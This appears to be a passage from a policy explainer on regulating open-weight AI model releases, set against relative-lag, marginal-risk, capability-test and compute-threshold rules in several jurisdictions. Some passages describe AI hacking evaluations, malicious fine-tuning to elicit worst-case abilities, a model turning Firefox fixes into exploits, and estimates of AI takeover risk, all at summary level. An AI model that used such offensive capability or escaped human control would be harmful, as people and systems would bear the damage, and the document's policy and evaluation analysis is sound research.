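These estimates may err in either direction. AISI didn't try hard to bring out the open models' full abilities, so they may be closer to the frontier than it found. Epoch AI says that open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, which would make them look closer than they are. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind closed models on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 set a new best for open models in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its general score, however, is only about four months behind.

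### What the lag gives defenders

AISI describes the lag as time for people defending computer systems to prepare. One of its simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, was the first to finish it, in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. An open model would finish the attack in August 2026 if the lag were four months, in November if it were seven, and in February 2027 if it were ten, the top of the 2025 range.

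These dates are rough. AISI warns that its July results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested by then, got about a third of the way through the attack. The simulated network also has no defenders responding to intrusions, so a model that completes the attack might still fail against a well-defended company.

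With a closed model's help, a software company can find and fix many flaws in a few months, but that time is much less useful to a hospital with old equipment. Even the fixes can help attackers, because they reveal where the flaws were. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

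Defenders also need access to the stronger model. Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators, who used GLM-5.2 instead. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, an AI safety researcher, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Closed providers could lift some restrictions for defenders they have checked, but a relative limit alone doesn't require this.

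Scott Alexander is more optimistic. In Astral Codex Ten, he estimates the lag at about six months and expects it to last. He argues that if closed models are trustworthy, they will have that time to warn people about dangerous open models and prepare, and that defenders will still have the advantage afterwards. But he also says that nobody currently knows how to make AI trustworthy in this sense. To deal with criminals, he relies more on governments than on the lag, and he expects governments to act after the first serious attacks.

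### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

A relative line allows a dangerous release whenever the leading model was as dangerous L months earlier. If the score measured hacking and L were 6, then from October 2026 a developer could publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, whether or not anyone had used the six months to prepare. Some harms are also much easier to cause than to prevent. A closed model can filter phishing emails within months, but protection against a new pathogen needs vaccines and factories, which better software can't produce in six months. This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to prevent catastrophes.

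A relative limit forbids harmless models when the whole field is weak. With L = 12, nobody could have published a model as capable as GPT-4 before March 2024, yet Marks thought GPT-4 wasn't capable enough to do significant damage. Rank tests have the same problem, since a top-ten criterion like the one in China's draft export rules covers ten models however weak they are. An exemption for clearly harmless models, like Larsen's, would help, but officials would then have to test for danger, which the relative limit was meant to avoid.

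The rule also always favours the company with the best closed model. For L months after each advance, that company can charge for access while rivals covered by the rule may not give away an equally capable model. A company that wants to catch up and publish its weights, perhaps because it can't compete by selling access, loses its main way of competing. A capability limit would also protect closed developers, but only from open-weight models that failed its tests.

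If the waiting period starts when a model is released, the leading company can also delay the date when others may match its best model by keeping that model for internal use. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models, and Mythos Preview isn't among the record holders on Epoch's index. Regulators could start the waiting period when training ends, but companies would then have to report models they were keeping secret.

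Better drafting could not remove this advantage, because the argument for permitting lagging models depends on someone trustworthy being ahead. Anyone who worries more about a few companies controlling AI than about criminals misusing it therefore has good reason to reject a relative limit.

### Comparing a release with what is already public

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with public models and information. If an equally capable model is available for download, forbidding another one achieves little, even if both are close to the closed frontier. Marks's test of "significant novel harms" is a version of this idea. He mentions a hackathon in which a copy of Llama 2, fine-tuned on virology data, gave participants useful instructions for obtaining and releasing the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. He doesn't count this as a new harm, because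 nobody knew how much worse the participants would have done with the internet alone.

A regulator could turn this into a relative limit by replacing B(t − L) with the best score among models whose weights are already public. A US export rule has used the best open model as a reference in this way. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the best open score was Kimi K3's 157.3, which was between the two limits that a six-month lag gave that month. The two rules would diverge if open models fell further behind. If open models were 18 months behind the leader, a six-month rule would let one release advance them by a year, while a rule based on the best open model would not.

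Larsen's aim of not pushing forward the frontier of open models comes close to a marginal rule. Applied strictly, it would freeze open models at their current level, because nobody could lawfully be the first to exceed it, unless a developer in another country did so and everyone else could then follow. Since many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, an American rule would let those companies decide how far American ones could go. Allowing small increases wouldn't solve the problem either, because monthly releases that each beat the last by two points would add up to 24 points a year, faster than the frontier has been moving.

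Comparing scores also leaves out differences in cost. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro doesn't get as far, but an attacker could afford nearly forty attempts with it for the price of one with GLM-5.2. A general index can also miss specialised models. Epoch AI says highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field, so a model trained mainly on virology could pass both the six-month rule and the marginal rule even if it were the most dangerous biology model anyone had published.

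## The case for a limit based on tested dangerous capabilities

The main argument for a capability limit is that it could catch dangerous models that a relative limit and a compute limit both miss. For example, testers who checked directly for help with biological weapons could catch a specialised virology model. An open-weight release does harm through what it lets people do, so a regulator should measure that directly. It should allow the release of harmless models and block dangerous ones, regardless of how much compute or money their training took.

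*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes compute as at best a first filter. A compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in AI companies' own safety frameworks, and the Forum treats them as a compromise between limits on compute and limits on risk itself. Aviation regulators limit risk itself, for example the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but nobody has enough data to do that reliably for AI.

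A capability limit also gives developers a reason to make their models safer to publish. A company could leave dangerous virology out of the training data and then publish a model that is excellent at everything else. A compute limit would not reward this, because training the filtered model takes about as much compute as training the unfiltered one. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, describes whether such filtering works as an open research question.

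### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify the harm. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, and said it couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt uses roughly that level of help as his threshold and focuses on biological weapons, which worried Anthropic most.

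He estimates that if developers published models past this threshold, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation. This is an average over possible futures. Most years would have few or no additional deaths, but a rare year would have millions. He starts from COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, and guesses that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 per cent.

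A 0.1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year, not Greenblatt's total of 100,000. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent, or the average pandemic more than three times as deadly as COVID-19. He says a few extremely deadly outcomes could account for much of the risk, which could explain the difference, but he calls the estimate quite uncertain, and it is best read as an order of magnitude.

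Greenblatt compares a world with these open releases to one where nobody publishes such a model and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Closed models may not have had those safeguards in 2025. He notes that OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 outscored expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, and that companies offered all three without them. He gave perhaps a 35 per cent chance that o3 was past the threshold if testers brought out its full abilities. If it was, would-be attackers could already get the help from a closed model, and an open release would have added fewer deaths than he estimates.

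The estimate also depends heavily on how many people want to cause a pandemic and are at least slightly competent, which nobody knows. Greenblatt worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, but he thinks strict screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on the buyers, could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have praised with reservations, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

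Outsiders couldn't easily check the figure. Greenblatt understood that experts in the field would give a similar one, and he knew of formal models based on expert surveys but thought they weren't public yet. A commenter on the post calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 per cent of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At the 2025 population that would be 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4 per cent. The commenter had little idea whether this was too low or too high.

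A laboratory trial from 2025 gives some reason to doubt that models had reached the threshold by then, since AI help did not make novices more successful. The trial isn't evidence against the figure of 100,000, which applies only to models past the threshold. Homeland Security News Wire reports that researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing holding the novices back, so a model that made fewer mistakes might help them more.

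### Why he would not campaign against release

Valued at $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. To match that, the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights, rather than selling access to the same model, would have to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to GDP, and Greenblatt doubts that they do. On those grounds alone, he would call the releases harmful.

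He changes his verdict because of a danger he considers much bigger. He puts the chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control, at roughly 30 per cent, and he expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people through takeover and other causes. He argues that open weights help outside researchers reduce that danger by letting them retrain a published model however they like, use a version that doesn't refuse requests and study its internal workings. He also thinks open weights make the public more aware of what AI can do, which helps against other risks, such as someone using AI to carry out a coup.

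Twenty per cent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so on Greenblatt's numbers a year of open releases would break even if it cut the eventual death toll by one part in 16,000. For someone who expected AI to kill 0.1 per cent of people, the cut would have to be more than 1 per cent.

But an equally small increase in the chance of takeover would double the harm. Greenblatt accepts that published models could help outsiders make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. He also suggests, more speculatively, that open models could slow progress by cutting the biggest companies' profits. He doesn't fully justify his view that the good effects are larger, because that depends on hard questions about how much the extra research and awareness are worth. His conclusion therefore depends much more on whether open weights make a takeover less likely at all than on whether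 the yearly toll is 30,000 or 100,000.

He says the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. They would also be lower if those researchers could do most of their work on weaker published models, because forbidding the strongest releases would then hinder safety research very little.

Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for publishing models past the threshold. He describes publishing them as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. But he also thinks that people worried mainly about takeover shouldn't campaign against publishing them, partly because open weights are popular and the fight would hurt them politically. He isn't persuaded that they should oppose early releases just to set a precedent for later ones.

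He would still call it "a unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to publish a model that had a reasonable chance of being past the threshold, unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. He says it would be unacceptable not to test for the danger. He also wants companies to keep the safety commitments they have made and to filter virology data out of training. He guesses the filtering might cut the risk two- or threefold.

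He would oppose releases of more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably be harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He is less certain about models that significantly speed up the development of biological weapons, but thinks releasing their weights would probably be harmful too.

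### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. On 24 July, technology companies opposed prohibiting open weights in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but later did, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

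The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition, because people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. They ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions".

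Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later with a statement in which Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He said that testing would have to be worldwide to be effective, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

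Neither side wants to ban open weights as a category, and the signatories also favour rigorous evaluation. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both signed, later wrote that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", and that risk also depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. That is close to the reasoning behind a capability limit.

It's unclear whether the letter and Anthropic's proposal differ on what should trigger a restriction, because the signatories didn't say whether "demonstrated harms" includes dangers that testers find before release. If it does, the letter is compatible with the proposal. If it means only harm that has already happened, governments would act only after thousands of people had downloaded the model that caused it.

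They also disagree about whether open weights would help defenders more than attackers. The signatories expect wide access to help defenders and compare open weights to open-source software, where outsiders can find and fix flaws. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers will gain more, and he worries most about biology. He argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did when the US government's Operation Warp Speed hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use.

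Anthropic wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but tests can only partly answer them. This is because testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker but can't tell from the model how quickly society could respond.

Amodei didn't say in his statement what should happen to a model that fails. A government might make the developer publish the results, add safeguards or keep the model closed, and only the last would limit open release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei went further on 10 June, writing that governments should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that this power is needed because AI is improving too quickly for transparency alone to be enough.

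The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month describes how an agency could use such a power. The agency could act if an evaluation found that a developer's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards. It could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more models until the problem was fixed or, in extreme cases, make the developer restrict access to models already in use.

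These remedies suit closed models, since a company can't restrict access to weights it has already published, and forbidding its next release doesn't affect those weights. To make the framework work for open weights, a legislature would have to require an evaluation before publication and make the company wait for the agency's decision.

Treating safeguards fairly is also difficult. Anthropic wants the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards while taking active safeguards into account. A closed model might pass because its filters block questions about pathogens, while an equally capable open model might fail because users could remove its safeguards. That is the right result if the aim is to prevent harm, but a test for all models would then restrict open ones more. That difference is unlikely to satisfy critics such as David Sacks, a White House adviser who, Axios reported,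 accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its closed-model business.

Anthropic's framework also uses criteria other than capability. It covers only companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small company with a cheap but dangerous model would not be covered. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and says a capability threshold might then make sense.

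*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the evaluator can't block a deployment under the proposal OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's. Such an evaluation can warn people about a dangerous model, but it doesn't limit release.

### From a threat to a decision

A regulator who wants a capability limit first has to choose a threat. Anthropic names biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The Centre for Future Generations uses two reports on biology to show that the choice matters even within one field. The US National Academies of Sciences looked at specialised tools, such as software for engineering proteins, and concluded that they couldn't yet produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. The RAND Corporation looked mainly at large language models and warned that they were rapidly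 approaching expert level in biology. Both thought that making a biological threat still took substantial expertise, but a regulator who read only one report might test the wrong kind of model.

The regulator then needs a threshold that specifies a kind of person, a task and an amount of help. "Helps with biological weapons" is too vague, because a textbook does that. One way to state the amount is

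uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with existing tools)

where P is the probability that such a person completes the task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 200 science graduates could carry out some dangerous procedure with a search engine, and 1 in 50 could with the model. The uplift is 1.5 percentage points, but one could also say that the model made success four times as likely. Either measure could go into a law. A law that said only "significant help" would leave the choice to the testers.

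Next, testers try to bring out the most the model can do. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as it could make them. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the models on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

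Closed models need a different test, because their users normally can't remove the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one OpenAI model with all its safeguards, with its external biological filters off, and with no biological safeguards. An early version without the filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, and OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. If OpenAI had planned to publish the weights, the version with no safeguards would have mattered most, because users could have removed the safeguards themselves, though even a thorough test can miss an ability.

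Testers also have to choose what to compare the model with. Suppose in the illustration that a model anyone can download already lets 1 in 60 graduates succeed. The new model would then add only a third of a percentage point, and a regulator might allow it, even though it adds 1.5 points compared with a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter version in which testers check whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat. Comparing a new model with public ones measures its marginal risk, but it makes the first release at each new level of danger the most important one to get right.

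Finally, somebody has to decide what to do with the results. The Centre for Future Generations proposes four levels of access:

- anyone can download the weights, which would remain appropriate for most models;
- only credentialed researchers can download them, much as approved scientists get medical data from UK Biobank;
- researchers can experiment on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights;
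- the developer withholds the model.

The two restricted levels are for frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but would be valuable to science. The Centre accepts that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any form of open access. It doesn't set the thresholds, but wants government AI safety institutes to develop them with outside experts. Downloads for credentialed researchers would be the hardest level to secure, because a single leaked copy would make the model public.

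The Centre argues that companies need common standards because they currently make inconsistent decisions. Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The Centre admits that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's risk tests. The comparison is good evidence that companies follow different rules, but weak evidence that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

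Thinking Machines decides in stages whether to publish a model's weights. It considers whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, for example whether organisations can fix their systems early and catch attacks in progress. If the evidence doesn't support publishing the weights, the company can offer monitored access, let customers fine-tune the model on its servers or give it to vetted defenders. It can publish the weights later if defences improve. This resembles Marks's rule that a release should wait until society can withstand it.

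Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, retrained the models to find their worst-case abilities and gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested the models for help with weapons and hacking. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. The company made the risk judgement itself, concluding that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models.

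Passing the tests could also oblige a company to publish. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety, and from theft of their models. In return, the companies would publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent evaluations. A company that would rather sell access might then hope its model fails, so evaluators would have to watch for companies exaggerating the danger.

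### How dangerous is too dangerous

People who favour testing have different levels of danger in mind. A limit on any uplift at all would forbid almost every useful model, since even good chemistry tutoring gives a little help to people who want to make poisons. A limit on substantial help to novices addresses the risk from the many people who lack the skill to make a known weapon. A limit on help with novel weapons addresses the risk from far fewer people, but vaccines and detection tests for a new pathogen might not exist.

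| What the model can do | How people have treated it |
|---|---|
| Add material risk compared with public open-weight models | Thinking Machines published Inkling after concluding that this was unlikely |
| Substantially help novices make known biological weapons | Anthropic couldn't rule this out for Opus 4 and kept the model closed; Greenblatt expects about 100,000 deaths a year from open releases but wouldn't campaign against them |
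| Significantly speed up the development of biological weapons | Greenblatt thinks publication would probably be harmful, with less confidence than for the next level |
| Make algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times faster, or survive and copy itself | Greenblatt thinks publication would probably be harmful |

Two regulators and Greenblatt could accept the same test results and still reach different conclusions about a release. Suppose a model greatly helps science graduates make a known virus but can't help experts design a new one, and no published model is as good. A regulator with a limit on help to novices would forbid its release, while one with a limit on novel weapons would allow it. Greenblatt would expect the release to cause many deaths, but he would still advise people worried about takeover not to campaign against it.

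People could also disagree about how certain testers need to be. Anthropic was cautious with Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model could give dangerous help. Greenblatt put the chance that o3 had this ability at 35 per cent, so a limit that applied whenever testers couldn't rule out the ability would have covered o3, but one that applied only when the ability was more likely than not wouldn't have. On his figures, the expected number of deaths if OpenAI had published o3's weights would have been about 35,000 a year. But the stricter standard comes close to requiring proof that a model is harmless, which a commenter on Marks's protocol thought would amount to a ban.

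## How laws and draft rules combine the measures

People publish too many models for any regulator to test each one for dangerous capabilities, so many policy researchers combine two of the measures. They use a compute threshold to select the models a regulator examines, and the results of the examination to determine what the developer may do with them.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter because it tends to rise with capability, developers can measure it early and outsiders can check it. But they also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, and say regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results would inform later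 decisions.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, takes the same position and describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A high threshold also spares small companies, universities and individual researchers, because training runs that large cost millions of dollars. The institute's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that compute is a poor basis for the final decision because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A rule based on compute can therefore easily stop serving its purpose.

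Combining a compute threshold with capability tests makes it much less harmful to flag a safe model by mistake. A ban on every release above 10^25 FLOP would keep a harmless model above the line closed, but if crossing the line only triggers a test, the developer can publish the model once it passes. A regulator can therefore set a lower threshold for testing than for prohibition, though it will still miss dangerous models below that threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by setting a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data that was a thousand times lower than its general one.

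Legislators and officials have drawn the filter in several ways:

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other ways to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (reporting duties) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 with mainly biological sequence data | None until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria |
| California's SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10^26 | Performance expected to match a 2024 model trained above 10^26 |
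| California's SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26, at a cost above $100 million | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25, at a cost above $10 million |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Designation by the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | None |
| China's draft export catalogue | 10^26 or more | At least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking |

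### The European Union

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition is relative to the leading models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model only creates a presumption that it meets the definition. A developer whose model crosses that threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

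The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A company that trained a leading model very efficiently could therefore still be covered, but only after the Commission noticed the model and designated it.

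The Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This count is broader than most estimates of training compute, which cover only the main run. The Commission can change the threshold as methods improve. The Institute for Law & AI cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a run of about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2026 would achieve what took 10^25 in mid-2024, when the EU adopted the Act. If the Commission left the threshold unchanged, it would have to rely increasingly on designating models individually.

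Under Article 53, a developer who publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk. The developer must then also prepare the documentation, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though protection against theft matters little once anyone can download the weights.

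None of these rules forbids a release or requires a company to get the Commission's approval before publishing. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This is a strong power over closed models, but for an open-weight model it would work only if the Commission acted before publication.

### California

California's SB 1047 came closest to writing the full combined position into law. Compute and cost thresholds determined which models the bill covered. It barred developers from releasing a covered model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause, or materially enable, a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The same test applied to modified versions, so a developer thinking of publishing weights had to consider how users might modify them.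 Developers judged the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could sue.

The May 2024 version of the bill also covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Like PauseAI's use of GPT-4, this was a fixed capability reference. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced this test with the $100 million cost condition, which applied in addition to the compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, that condition would have exempted models trained with far more than 10^26 FLOP. An agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but changing the cost figure would have required a new statute.

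Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any compute filter, and the general benchmarks in the May version would have addressed only part of it.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by compute alone. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. Publishing weights counts as deployment because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when deploying it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments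 of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the release ban in SB 1047, so a developer can publish a model that did badly in the developer's own tests. The law does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework not to publish the weights of a model past some danger threshold, publishing them would break the law. However, a company does not have to set such a limit, and it can revise its framework before a release if it publishes the change and its reasons.

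### American federal rules

Executive Order 14110's capability definition covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. However, its reporting duties relied on the compute thresholds until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria. Companies had to give the government information but didn't need its permission to publish their models. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

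Days earlier, the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Its compute threshold was also 10^26. The rule exempted all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, applying the idea of marginal risk.

As a result, if a company had published a model better than any earlier open-weight model, more closed models would have dropped out of the controls. The rule gave the government no way to stop the company from publishing.

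ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) dates the end of the diffusion rule to May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and stop enforcing it. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, citing TechCrunch, reports that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 revoked it. Both dates can be right if the November rule formally revoked a rule the department had already stopped enforcing.

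The department has intervened more forcefully with closed models. In June 2026 it asked Anthropic, on national security grounds, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restrictions, according to an Associated Press report (Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Anthropic could cut off and restore access only because it had kept the weights.

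### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), says 23 of them concern AI and invites comments until 15 November. No other rule in the table uses as many kinds of measure. The entry on large models uses compute, size and rank, while other entries depend on training data or dangerous uses.

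According to ChinaTalk, a licence would be necessary to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities are at a "global leading level", which a note explains as a top-ten place in public evaluations.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, also treats the conditions as alternatives, and the Associated Press joins size and capability with "or". The Straits Times suggests instead that a model must also have been trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. The law firm describes training on such data as a separate ground for restriction with its own exceptions, including one for models whose training data is no more than 0.1 per cent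 important data, if the developer meets further conditions. The law firm and ChinaTalk both went through the draft entry by entry, so their reading is more likely to be right.

The compute condition currently has no effect, because Chinese companies' largest training runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. The parameter condition matters more, since four Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk considers parameter count a much better guide than compute to the strongest Chinese models, because developers there are short of chips and often use mixture-of-experts designs. But developers choose the number of parameters, so they could keep a model just under the limit.

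The ranking condition is the broadest. Models can be ranked on overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. ChinaTalk thinks a top-ten place on any one of these could be enough. If so, the condition isn't aimed only at danger, because a popular but mediocre model could need a licence, and so could a small model that ranked among the world's safest.

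The draft is lenient toward weights that are already public. The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so people who have downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies an incentive to publish large models quickly, before the rule becomes final.

New open releases would need a licence. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the commerce ministry as saying that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get one automatically and could basically export as soon as they filed. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that this assurance is clear enough to rely on. If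 officials could refuse or delay these licences, they would have real power over open releases.

A Chinese company would ordinarily need a licence to give a restricted model's weights to one foreign customer to run on the customer's own servers, but a company that published the same weights to the whole world would get a licence automatically. This is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a known customer is much easier to watch than everyone with an internet connection. Foreigners could also use the model through the developer's service without a licence, because the ministry places such use outside the controls.

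The rules make more sense as protection for Chinese technology. ChinaTalk puts the large-model entry among the controls that seem mainly about intellectual property. Besides weights, the entry covers source code and methods for training and running models more efficiently, much of which companies keep private even when they publish weights. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). That suits a government guarding a competitive lead, whereas one worried about misuse would want to keep a dangerous model listed even after better ones appeared, at least until defences had improved.

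The licensing rules are still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and they judge for themselves whether an export is covered. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This is decent evidence that registration doesn't block open releases, but weaker evidence about the future licences, since the government had an obvious interest in publicising two quick successes.

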